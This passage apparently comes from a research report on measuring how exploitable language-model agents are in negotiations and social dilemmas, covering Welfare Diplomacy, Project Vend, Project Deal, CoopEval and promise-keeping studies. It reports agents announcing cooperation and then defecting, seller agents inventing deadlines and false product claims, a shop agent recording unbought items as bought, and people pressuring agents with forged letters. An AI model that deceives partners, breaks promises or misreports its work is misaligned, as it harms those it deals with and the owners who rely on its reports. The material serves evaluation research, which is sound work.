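The loss matters most to the agent's owner, while the gain also affects others, because it rewards defection.

An exploiter can also gain without causing any loss by this definition. If a partner alternates between cooperating and defecting, starting with cooperation, an agent that always cooperates earns 15 points over ten rounds, 5 more than it could have secured alone. The partner earns 40, which is 10 more than it would have earned by always cooperating. A tester who measured only the agent's loss would miss this exploitation.

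### Welfare Diplomacy

The first clear case in language models came from a board game. In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power, negotiate in private and move military units to capture territories called supply centres. The first to hold 18 centres wins, so no alliance can last. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, changed the rules so that the game ends after a fixed number of years and has no winner. Instead, players try to collect as many welfare points as they can. Each winter, a player receives

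welfare points = supply centres held − military units on the board.

A country with five centres gets no points that year if it has five units, but 4 points if it has only one. All seven players can therefore score well by disarming, but a disarmed country is easy to invade. Mukobi and colleagues proved that early disarmament can be stable on a simplified map with at least six players, except in very short games. Disarming early earns every player more points than disarming later, but it only works if the others can punish a player that rearms.

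The researchers first had copies of one model play all seven countries, in ten-year games with three rounds of messages per turn. They measured the result by Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' average yearly points together:

W = u₁ × u₂ × … × u₇.

The reported score is the seventh root of W, which is the geometric mean of the seven players' points. It favours even outcomes. If all seven players earn 3 points a year, the root is 3. If six earn 3.5 and one earns nothing, the total is the same but the root is 0. GPT-4 scored highest. Both it and Claude 2.0 beat players that moved at random, but many of the other models didn't.

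Next, the researchers replaced one or two of the countries with exploiters and calculated

E = max over C of [ min over i in C of ( uᵢ(exploiters in C, model elsewhere) − uᵢ(model everywhere) ) ].

The terms mean the following:

- **C** is the coalition, meaning the one or two countries that the exploiters play.
- **The first uᵢ** is the yearly points of exploiter i when the tested model plays all the other countries.
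- **The second uᵢ** is what the same country earned when the model played all seven.
- **The minimum** picks the less successful member of the coalition, so E is positive only if every member gains.
- **The maximum** picks the most profitable of the coalitions that the researchers tried.

With one exploiter, the minimum has no effect, and E is the largest exploiter gain for any one country. The formula leaves out what the other countries lost.

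The exploiters began by playing as GPT-4, negotiating and disarming like everyone else. They attacked once the other players had ten or fewer units in total, or after three years if that came first. To attack, they switched to a program that had learned standard Diplomacy by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward). When an exploiter held more than ten centres, or only two years remained, it went back to playing as GPT-4, disarmed and collected its points.

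A single exploiter could profit. Adding a second lowered E, because the two had to share the conquered territory and the formula uses the result of the less successful one. The models left centres undefended and kept disarming beside plainly aggressive neighbours. Mukobi and colleagues call the models' messages and reasoning "extremely dovish and credulous", because the models kept attributing peaceful motives to the exploiters long after the attacks began. High welfare in self-play had shown only that these models could cooperate with copies of themselves.

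### What later models do

Those models are now outdated, and results for their successors are mixed. In the supplier contracts discussed earlier, recent models protected themselves fairly well against a supplier that defected immediately. But Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, found severe exploitation when they put models from different companies together.

Their clearest case was the diner's dilemma, in which five agents split a restaurant bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Everyone gets 3 points if all order cheap and 2 if all order expensive, but each diner scores more by ordering the expensive meal, whatever the others order. Before ordering, the agents take turns announcing their choices, but the announcements aren't binding. The table shows average points per round when one agent played with four agents running another model and announced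 first. An agent can secure 2 points a round by always ordering the expensive meal, so the loss is how far its average falls below 2.

| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent's points | Points for each of the others | Exploitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 | 1.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 | 1.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

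Llama tended to treat the others' announcements as promises, while GPT and Claude announced "cheap" and then ordered the expensive option. Llama did worse when it heard more announcements. When it spoke last, its average fell to 0.23 points among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

Llama could lose this much without cooperating very often. Each expensive order takes 1.2 points from everyone at the table, so a diner who orders cheap while the other four order expensive gets −1.8 instead of the 2 it would get by also ordering expensive. If the others ordered expensive every time, Llama's averages imply that it ordered cheap in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. An agent with a modest cooperation rate can therefore be highly exploitable if it cooperates when others don't.

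GPT and Claude took advantage of Llama, but each earned less than the 3 points they would have had if all five had ordered the cheap option. The payoff gaps were much smaller in the study's other games, at most 0.45 in a public goods game, so Llama's losses in this game don't show how exploitable it is in general.

An agent that was not built to exploit others may still start exploiting a naive partner. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studies reasoning models playing a 30-round prisoner's dilemma against fixed strategies. In one example, a model's probability of defecting rose sharply once it had concluded in its reasoning that its opponent always cooperated.

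### Why scripted defectors are too easy

A constant defector is the most obvious exploiter to test with, but its first move reveals its strategy. Language models generally cope well with scripted opponents. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, they played in a tournament with 240 classical strategies and did at least as well as the best of these.

More patient exploiters can give a different result, as the next table shows for ten-round matches. The prober defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2. If the agent retaliates in round 2, the prober cooperates from then on; otherwise it defects in every remaining round.

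| Exploiter | Always cooperate: points | Always cooperate: exploiter gain | Tit-for-tat: points | Tit-for-tat: exploiter gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0 | +20 | 9 | −16 |
| Cooperates for five rounds, then defects | 15 | +10 | 19 | −6 |
| Alternates, starting with cooperation | 15 | +10 | 23 | −2 |
| Probes once | 3 | +18 | 29 | −1 |
| Defects only in the last round | 27 | +2 | 27 | +2 |

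Only the partner in the last row exploits tit-for-tat. It knows when the game ends, so it can cooperate for nine rounds and then defect when tit-for-tat has no chance to respond.

Partners that cooperate before betraying the agent also make the loss harder to measure. In the second row, always cooperate earns 15 points, more than the 10 it could have guaranteed itself, even though it gets nothing in the last five rounds. The tester should therefore measure the loss from the betrayal onward. The agent could have guaranteed itself 5 points over those five rounds. Always cooperate earns 0, a loss of 5, and tit-for-tat earns 4, a loss of 1.

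A prober is useful because it acts like a cautious exploiter, which checks that a target is easy before exploiting it. An agent that retaliates and then accepts an apology, as one did after a single betrayal in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), gives the prober no reason to keep defecting.

### Partners that plead

A language model reads its partner's messages as well as its moves, unlike tit-for-tat, which responds only to moves. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) includes a "desperate" bargaining persona that exaggerates its hardship to win sympathy. In one exchange, the other side considered pressing for a better price, then decided from the pleading that its partner could not go any further. In another, a negotiator dismissed an emotional appeal as a tactic.

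Exploiters can discover deceptive tactics without being told to use them. In *EvoEmo* (2025), seller agents optimised for payoff learned to invent deadlines and make false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it.

A tester can measure the effect of a plea by running a negotiation twice with the same offers, once with the plea and once with neutral messages. Any extra concession in the run with the plea is a response to it. A real hardship may justify a concession, so the test should use claims of hardship that the agent can check.

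### An estimate is only a lower bound

An agent's exploitability is the largest gain any partner could make from it. A tester can measure only the largest gain among the partners they tried, which may be smaller.

A tester can try every possible sequence of partner moves against a simple script. With two choices in each of ten rounds, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. The best one earns the partner 32 points against tit-for-tat, so tit-for-tat's exact exploitability in this game is +2. A tester who tried only always defect would have reported −16. A tester can't try every possibility against an agent that reads free text, because a partner can say anything.

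Mukobi and colleagues first tried to make exploiters by prompting language models. These were much less effective than exploiters trained with reinforcement learning, so the same victims would have looked safer if tested only with prompted exploiters. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to produce agents that exploit others.

Better planning can also make an exploiter much more damaging. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) put one uncooperative agent in a group of four that shared a resource such as a fishery. When all four GPT-4.1 Mini agents cooperated, the resource lasted the full 12 rounds. With one defector, it lasted 5.2 rounds on average. The researchers then varied how carefully a second model planned the defector's behaviour, and measured the effect on an overall health score that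 starts at 100%. With a single unchecked plan, the score fell to 51.1%. When the planner wrote several plans, rejected invalid ones, chose the best and revised it during play, the score fell to 16.1%. The other three agents ran on the same model both times, but they looked about three times as robust against the cruder exploiter.

This health score combines survival, total catch, equality and overuse, so it measures damage to the group rather than how much the exploiters gained. The defectors may have damaged the group without gaining from it. The average catch per agent fell from 120 units to 47.7, and given the reported inequality between agents, the defectors probably caught less on average than they would have by cooperating.

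Chance can also push an estimate above the true value, because the highest of several noisy results tends to be partly luck. Mukobi and colleagues ran only one game for each set of exploiters and then picked the most profitable coalition. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing the strongest exploiter in one batch of games and measuring its gain in a fresh batch. Publishing how the exploiters were made and how many were tried also helps, because failing to find an exploit is weak evidence if the search was brief.

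### Agents that refuse everyone

Exploitation loss has the same weakness as a worst-case score, since an agent that always defects gets a perfect score of zero against every partner. A tester should therefore report exploitation loss together with what the agent gains from partners willing to cooperate.

Exploiter gain can also mislead here. A partner that defects against an agent that always defects earns 10 points and would have earned 0 by cooperating. The formula gives a gain of 10, although the partner was only protecting itself.

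Current models can make this opposite error. When Claude Opus 4.6 joined the four GPT-5.2 agents, no agent exploited another, but all of them ordered the expensive meal and earned 2 points instead of 3. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing these orders, and their ratings of one another's trustworthiness had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5.

An extortionate program cooperates just often enough that its partner earns more by cooperating than by defecting, while the program keeps the larger share of the benefit. Against such programs, the small reasoning models that Jung and colleagues tested ended up close to mutual defection, and each side earned about 1 point a round. This denied the extortioner its profit, but the models also earned less than they would have by cooperating. Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction-following model, tended to cooperate as much or more after a betrayal.

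Price negotiations show the same trade-off. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) told buyer and seller agents to display particular emotions while they haggled over 350 real products. The buyer's budget was 20% above the retail price in half of the negotiations and below the seller's minimum in the other half, where the right outcome was no deal. This is a good design because it tests whether an agent can refuse a bad deal as well as reach a good one.

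The next table shows four kinds of buyer. Its last column multiplies the first two, counting a failed negotiation as no discount.

| Buyer's emotion | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average discount when there was a deal | Average discount per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 28.9% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Fearful | 3.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Angry | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

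Fearful buyers got the best prices on completed deals, but they closed so few that happy buyers saved nearly five times as much per negotiation. A tester who looked only at completed deals would have ranked the fearful buyers first. Angry buyers drew steep concessions from sellers but then almost never accepted an offer.

The study used older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its rates combine both budgets. A score based on this design should separate the two budgets, so that refusing an impossible deal doesn't count as a failure. Luca and colleagues also track how often a buyer exceeds its budget or a seller goes below its cost. These cases are close to exploitation losses, since the agent could have done better by walking away.

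### Project Vend

Evidence from practice is messier, because an agent can lose money without anyone exploiting it. Both happened in the experiment that Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees and promptly tried to make it misbehave. The shop lost money, for reasons of two kinds:

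| Giving way to customers | Plain error |
|---|---|
| Handed out numerous discount codes when customers pressed for them | Told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist |
| Let customers lower prices it had already quoted | Passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online |
| Gave away items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube | Priced metal cubes without research, sometimes below cost |
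| Announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days | Charged $3 for a drink that was free in the fridge next to it |

The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Customers had asked for the cubes, but the low price was Claudius's own mistake. Counting the whole loss as exploitation would therefore overstate how easily customers could pressure Claudius.

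A tester can check why a software agent sold at a loss by replaying the sale with a customer who orders the same item but asks for no favours. If the agent still sells below cost, it has made an error. If it charges a proper price, the original customer's pressure probably caused the loss.

Anthropic's follow-up *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Claudius now had records of its customers, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and reported to another Claude agent that acted as chief executive. After the chief executive was added, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. The chief executive also rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.

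But it approved about eight times as many as it rejected, or more than 800. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic notes that both gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part. A tester who counted only discounts would have seen a large improvement. The total value of all concessions is a better measure, because an agent can give fewer discounts but make other concessions instead.

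The shop became more profitable, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a rule that Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. This rule mainly reduces errors. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals, so the fall in discounts doesn't show how much better the agent resisted pressure.

Claudius still had trouble with determined customers. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius believed it. The agents were also ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until somebody told them that US law forbids it, though that mistake was due to ignorance of the law rather than a concession.

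Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arose because training the models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. It also let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the setups from both phases. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

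### Later shops

By June 2026, a newer agent from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, was turning down more requests. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried to break an agent called Vendo, which was buying supplies for a conference. It refused to order firearms and marijuana, even though one editor sent a forged letter on hotel stationery to make a request look official. But it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the event.

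These refusals are weaker evidence of commercial toughness than they may seem. The first Claudius also refused requests for harmful goods in the same month it gave away tungsten cubes. A model may have learned to refuse dangerous requests without learning to refuse requests for discounts, so a tester needs to try both kinds.

An agent's errors can also look like kindness. Andon Labs set up an agent called Luna to manage a shop in San Francisco, where one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna dismissed them. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, but an observer might take the delay for great patience. Luna had earlier forgotten to schedule anyone for the opening day, as SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports. A loss at such a shop also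 doesn't show that customers are exploiting the agent, because the rent alone is $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

### When both sides are agents

In a market where agents represent both buyer and seller, a weaker agent can do badly without making an obvious mistake. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test in which 69 employees each had $100 to spend and let Claude agents trade their belongings. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, in the market whose deals the employees honoured.

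The company ran four versions of this market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The buyer's agent was playing a down-on-his-luck cowboy and pleading for a lower price. A single pair of sales isn't enough evidence that the pleading worked.

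Sales from Opus to Haiku averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. This $5.55 gap is less reliable than the other figures because the two groups of sales may have included different items.

A stronger agent can take more of the benefit from a trade without causing the other side an exploitation loss. Someone who sells a bike for $38 may still prefer the money to the bike, and is then better off than with no deal. To detect the uneven split, a tester has to know the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay, and calculate how much of the difference each side got.

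Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on its price, once the researchers accounted for higher asking prices. At least in this market, the agent's ability mattered more than the bargaining style its owner requested.

The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice that they were getting worse deals. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is perfectly fair, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the deals Haiku got them. A company can't rely on complaints to find out that its agent is getting poor deals. It has to compare the agent's results with those of another agent selling the same goods.

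## Testing commitment with contracts and mediators

An agent that deals with a stranger only once has no record to judge the stranger by and no later round in which to retaliate. If it cooperates on trust, it may get nothing in return. A binding commitment made before anyone moves solves this by making defection unprofitable for the partner, or by letting the agent cooperate only if the partner does too.

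### A binding side payment

Suppose two players sign a binding contract before playing one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Under the contract, anyone who defects must pay the other player 3 points. Economists call such a transfer a side payment. The table gives the new payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
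| **Defect** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Defecting now scores 2 points if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner defects. Cooperating scores 3 in both cases, so an agent no longer has to trust its partner in order to cooperate.

The payment must be more than 2 points for cooperation to be the better choice whatever the other player does. If the payment is x points, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 for cooperating and 5 − x for defecting, and a player facing a defector gets x for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

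The terms also have to bind both sides. Suppose only the first player forfeits points for defecting. It will then cooperate to avoid losing 3 points, and the second player will defect and collect 5. The first player gets 0, but could have gotten 1 by refusing to sign and then defecting. An agent that signs whatever its partner proposes is therefore as exploitable as one that always cooperates. It may even be worse off, because a contract can require it to give up any number of points.

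### A mediator

A mediator is a third party that moves on behalf of any player who delegates to it, following a rule that everybody knows in advance. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. The table shows the row player's points.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 | 1 |
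| **Delegate** | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Delegating never scores less than defecting, and it scores more when the partner delegates too. It guarantees at least 1 point, so there is no exploitation loss. A naive cooperator that ignores the mediator does badly even with partners willing to cooperate, because the mediator defects against it on their behalf.

As with contracts, a small flaw in a mediator's rule can remove the protection. If the mediator cooperates even when only one player delegates to it, that player becomes an unconditional cooperator.

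Larger groups need a stricter rule. Suppose three players in a public goods game each have 1 point to keep or contribute, and the multiplier is 1.5. Each gets 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A mediator that contributes only when all three delegate gives each player a reason to join. If it contributes when only two have delegated, the third can stay out and get 2 points, while the other two get 1 each. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar result with trained agents. When the mediator only maximised its members' welfare, two of the three agents joined and the third exploited it. A mediator trained under extra constraints reached the best outcome for the group.

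### The CoopEval benchmark

*CoopEval*, from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, compares contracts and mediators with two other ways of supporting cooperation. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning, which they count as six models. The models played four social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** mutual cooperation pays 2 points each, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0.
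- **Public goods:** this is the three-player game described above.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both get that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut slightly.
- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

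The models played each game as it stands and with each of four mechanisms added:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and can see their last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but players can see a new partner's recent games. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's former partners, and so on.
- **Mediation:** each player proposes a mediator, all of them vote on the proposals, and each then decides whether to delegate to the winner.
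- **Contracts:** players propose and vote on side payments in the same way. The winning contract takes effect only if everybody signs it.

The researchers told the model in every prompt to maximise its own points. The benchmark therefore tests whether a self-interested agent can reach cooperation, and is weak evidence of how kind the agent is by default. The researchers also proved that each of the four mechanisms can make full cooperation an equilibrium, though repetition and reputation require enough future rounds. But universal defection remains an equilibrium too, so the proof does not predict what the models will do.

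The models played in every possible combination, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions. The table shows their average payoff on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after replicator dynamics, in which better-scoring models spread through the population.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | After replicator dynamics |
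|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own games | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. These included the two that didn't reason at length, so lengthy reasoning can't be the only cause of defection.

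Reputation did much worse than repetition. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two Gemini versions free-rode or undercut in at least half of its first rounds under reputation, before any record existed. Fuller records lowered payoffs further. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde, the benchmark's lead author, suggests that mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can see what they change. An agent can read the new incentives directly in a contract, but under a reputation system it has to interpret a long history. Tewolde also warns that the study tried only one or two versions of each mechanism, so a better reputation system might change the ranking.

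### Three ways to rank the models

*CoopEval* ranks the models by three measures. One is the *mean payoff*, which averages an agent's results over all match-ups and so treats every model as equally common. Another is the agent's payoff against the population that remains after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics.

The third, the *deviation rating*, comes from Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*. It measures how much players would gain or lose by switching to a given agent. Let σ(i, j) be the probability that agent i meets agent j, and u(i, j) what i earns. In a symmetric two-player game, the rating of agent k is

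r(k) = Σ σ(i, j) [u(k, j) − u(i, j)].

The method chooses the probabilities that make the largest of these gains as small as possible. It fixes the ratings of the agents that reach this maximum, then repeats the step for the rest. The resulting mix of match-ups is a coarse correlated equilibrium, so nobody can gain by always using one particular agent instead. This means every rating is zero or negative. Higher ratings are better.

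In a single prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, the method puts all the probability on both players defecting. Defecting has a rating of 0, and cooperating has a rating of −1 because switching to it would lower a player's payoff from 1 to 0. With the 3-point side payment, the method puts all the probability on both players cooperating. Cooperating then has a rating of 0, and defecting has a rating of −1 because switching to it would lower a player's payoff from 3 to 2.

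Marris and colleagues prove that if one agent does at least as well as another against every partner, its deviation rating is at least as high. In the earlier ten-round matches, tit-for-tat did at least as well as always cooperate against all three partners, so the naive agent can't outrank it. But the same result means that a cooperator can't outrank a defector in a single round without a mechanism. A high rating shows that an agent is good at pursuing its own payoff, which requires cooperation only in a well-designed game.

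Second, adding copies of an agent does not change any agent's rating. This removes the distortion caused by having two nearly identical bots in a partner pool, which is useful in a benchmark with two versions of the same Gemini model.

The next table compares the three measures under contracts. The last column gives each model's average rank by deviation rating across the four games, so lower is better.

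| Model | Mean payoff | After replicator dynamics | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 1.138 | 0.999 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 1.055 | 0.979 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.778 | 0.714 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.557 | 0.798 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.372 | 4.8 |

Both Gemini versions have mean payoffs above 1, more than they would get if everyone cooperated. Side payments only move points between players, so some of the gain must have come from their partners.

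### What happened to the cooperative models

Without a mechanism, GPT-4o was the most cooperative model. It cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode about 80% of the time. It also had the lowest mean payoff under every arrangement except reputation.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that cooperates among defectors scores much lower than they do. Suppose one model cooperates half the time and the other five always defect, and each plays all six, including a copy of itself. With *CoopEval*'s payoffs, the half-cooperator averages 0.67 points and the defectors 1.17. In the actual results, GPT-4o averaged 0.72 and the other models between 1.06 and 1.28. When successful models could spread, GPT-4o disappeared, and the average payoff fell because the remaining models had no cooperator to exploit.

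GPT-4o is a poor example of a naive cooperator, though. It sometimes recognised that one option was best whatever the others did, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". It also did not consistently delegate to mediators that would have protected it. Its low scores show that unconditional concessions lose points, but poor play contributed at least as much to those scores as generosity did.

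*CoopEval* reports that Claude, by contrast, was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, though this usually stopped mattering once GPT-4o and Qwen, which occasionally defected, became rarer. The problem was clearest in the public goods game, where Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have got under full cooperation.

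Claude's loss may not reflect a habit. The margin of error on its average is 0.62. If that is a standard error, three repetitions would produce it if two scored about 1.47 and the third about −0.40. A score that low would require side payments, since the worst possible result without them is 0.5. A single extreme contract could account for most of the loss, so a tester would want to read the contracts before calling the model exploitable.

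Qwen, by contrast, began as the second-best model in one set of public goods games with contracts and ended as the second-worst after the population had changed. Its early success apparently depended on partners that later became rare. A tester who used only the mean payoff would have rated Qwen highly for doing well among agents that competent users would soon stop choosing.

The same comparison favours Claude. In the table, it ranks below Qwen on mean payoff but above it on the other two measures. Mean payoff is the better guide for a market still full of careless and opportunistic partners.

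### What a commitment test should record

An agent's payoff under contracts depends on several skills. The agent may do well because it wrote a good contract or because another player did. A commitment test should therefore separately record the four things listed in the table, which also shows how far CoopEval covers each.

| What to record | Covered by CoopEval? |
|---|---|
| Does the agent propose sound terms? | Yes, by checking whether each proposal makes cooperation stable |
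| Does it reject bad terms? | Partly, through votes and signatures |
| Does it keep its word when that is costly? | No, because contracts and mediators take effect automatically |
| Does it notice when a partner breaks an agreement? | No, because nobody can break one |

The models' proposals were fairly good. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, where GPT-4o's designs often failed. In the public goods game, 94% of contracts made cooperating at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other players did. Fewer contracts met this standard in the trust game, where Claude, the model that was sometimes too nice, did best with 83%, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

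One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, because the players could vote for it. A model that can't write a sound contract may therefore still get a high payoff by signing another player's, which makes it harder to test whether a model can write one itself.

Votes and signatures are weaker evidence of whether an agent rejects bad terms. The agents saw whatever their partners proposed, and the vote removed many bad proposals before anyone had to decide whether to sign. A better test would give every agent the same set of contracts, including some with payments that are too small, some that bind only one side, and some with a ruinous penalty. The tester would then count the bad contracts each agent signs and the good ones it refuses, because an agent can avoid every bad contract by signing nothing.

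### Fair terms and unequal partners

The right answer also depends on what each side could get without a deal. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a four-by-four board and give up a coloured chip for each square they enter. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points, and each leftover chip is worth 5. Each player has chips of mostly one colour, so one may need the other to give up chips for some squares.

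On the unequal boards, the stronger player can finish alone with 70 points, while the weaker player gets nothing without help. If each player pays for one of the other's moves, the stronger player still ends up with 70, so it has to ask for more help than it gives to gain anything. Without contracts, none of the six models tested produced a game on these boards in which both players scored more than they could have alone.

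Contracts that fixed who would pay for which squares raised the weaker player's score by 68% on average but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. About half of the contracts on unequal boards assigned each side the same number of squares. This left the stronger player with no benefit from cooperating, even though the split looks fair.

Another kind of contract let players transfer points at the end. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one side received transferred points. Such terms can still benefit the player giving up points, even though they may look exploitative. A weaker player that gives up all 20 points for reaching the goal still keeps 5 for each leftover chip, compared with 0 if it never reaches the goal. A tester should therefore judge a contract by comparing each side's payoff with what it could get by refusing the contract, rather than by whether the terms are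 equal.

The models accepted contracts 86% of the time on average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67%. We can't tell whether Haiku was careful or just hard to satisfy without knowing which contracts it refused.

The wording mattered too. The next table shows how often both players reached the goal on boards where each needed the other's help.

| Agreement | Both players finished |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
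| Negotiation kept in ordinary language, with a model judging what it covers | 46% |
| Negotiation turned into a precise list of payments | 79% |

The contracts in ordinary language covered about as many squares as the precise ones, usually too few to reach the goal, so players still had to make further trades. Players with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many of these trades as players with precise ones. When they refused a trade, they nearly always gave the contract as the reason. An agent can harm itself by relying too much on an agreement, even when its partner does nothing wrong.

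### Promises that an agent can break

A test of whether an agent keeps its promises has to make breaking them possible and profitable. CT-Bench does this when players promise, without a binding contract, to spend a chip on a partner's later move. A player who keeps the promise uses up a chip worth 5 points. Haiku 4.5 failed to keep these promises 1% of the time, GPT-4.1 23%, and Qwen3-30B 94%. These rates include cases in which the player had run out of the right chips, so some failures come from bad planning rather than bad faith.

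*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often nine models broke promises in six one-shot games. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then let it choose its real move in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, 68.2%, and Qwen3-30B the lowest, 29.4%.

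Qwen3-30B thus broke the fewest promises in one study and the most in the other. The tasks differ too much for the two rates to contradict each other, but neither rate measures the model's reliability in general. The models in Shi and colleagues' games also never chose their announcements, and a model that ignores a statement somebody else wrote for it may be more likely to keep a promise it makes itself.

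Breaking a promise can also be harmless. In one of these games, a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half of the players go. If all of them have announced that they will stay at home, one can go anyway and enjoy it without hurting anyone. The models took such harmless gains in 72.9% of the cases where they were available. They made selfish moves, which helped them and hurt the group, in 38.4% of the cases where those were possible. The selfish rate is closer to what a commitment test should measure.

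A falling rate of broken promises can also be misleading. In Shi and colleagues' *When Agents Lie*, groups of Claude agents playing a repeated restaurant game broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second. An agent can lower its rate by promising to order the cheap meal and doing so, or by announcing the expensive meal and ordering it. The second agent is honest but still doesn't cooperate, so the tester has to record what each agent promised as well as whether it kept the promise.

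An agent may also promise something it can't do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies this idea to language-model agents, whose abilities depend on their setup. For instance, an agent with no memory between conversations can't keep a promise to follow up next week unless it leaves a note. A good negotiator would know this and not make the promise.

A direct test would let the agent choose its own promise, ensure that the agent can keep it, and then increase how much the agent loses by keeping it from one game to the next. This would show how large the loss must be before the agent breaks its promise, which is more informative for an owner than a single rate of broken promises.

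To test whether the agent notices a breach, the tester needs a scripted partner that sometimes fails to deliver. The partner might openly refuse in some games, deliver slightly less than it promised in others, and deliver in full in the rest. The tester can then count how often the agent objects, claims the agreed penalty or withholds its next delivery, and how often it does so without cause. An agent that misses breaches can suffer losses, as Llama 4 Maverick did in the restaurant game when it kept acting on announcements that its partners had already broken.

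### Agents that read each other's programs

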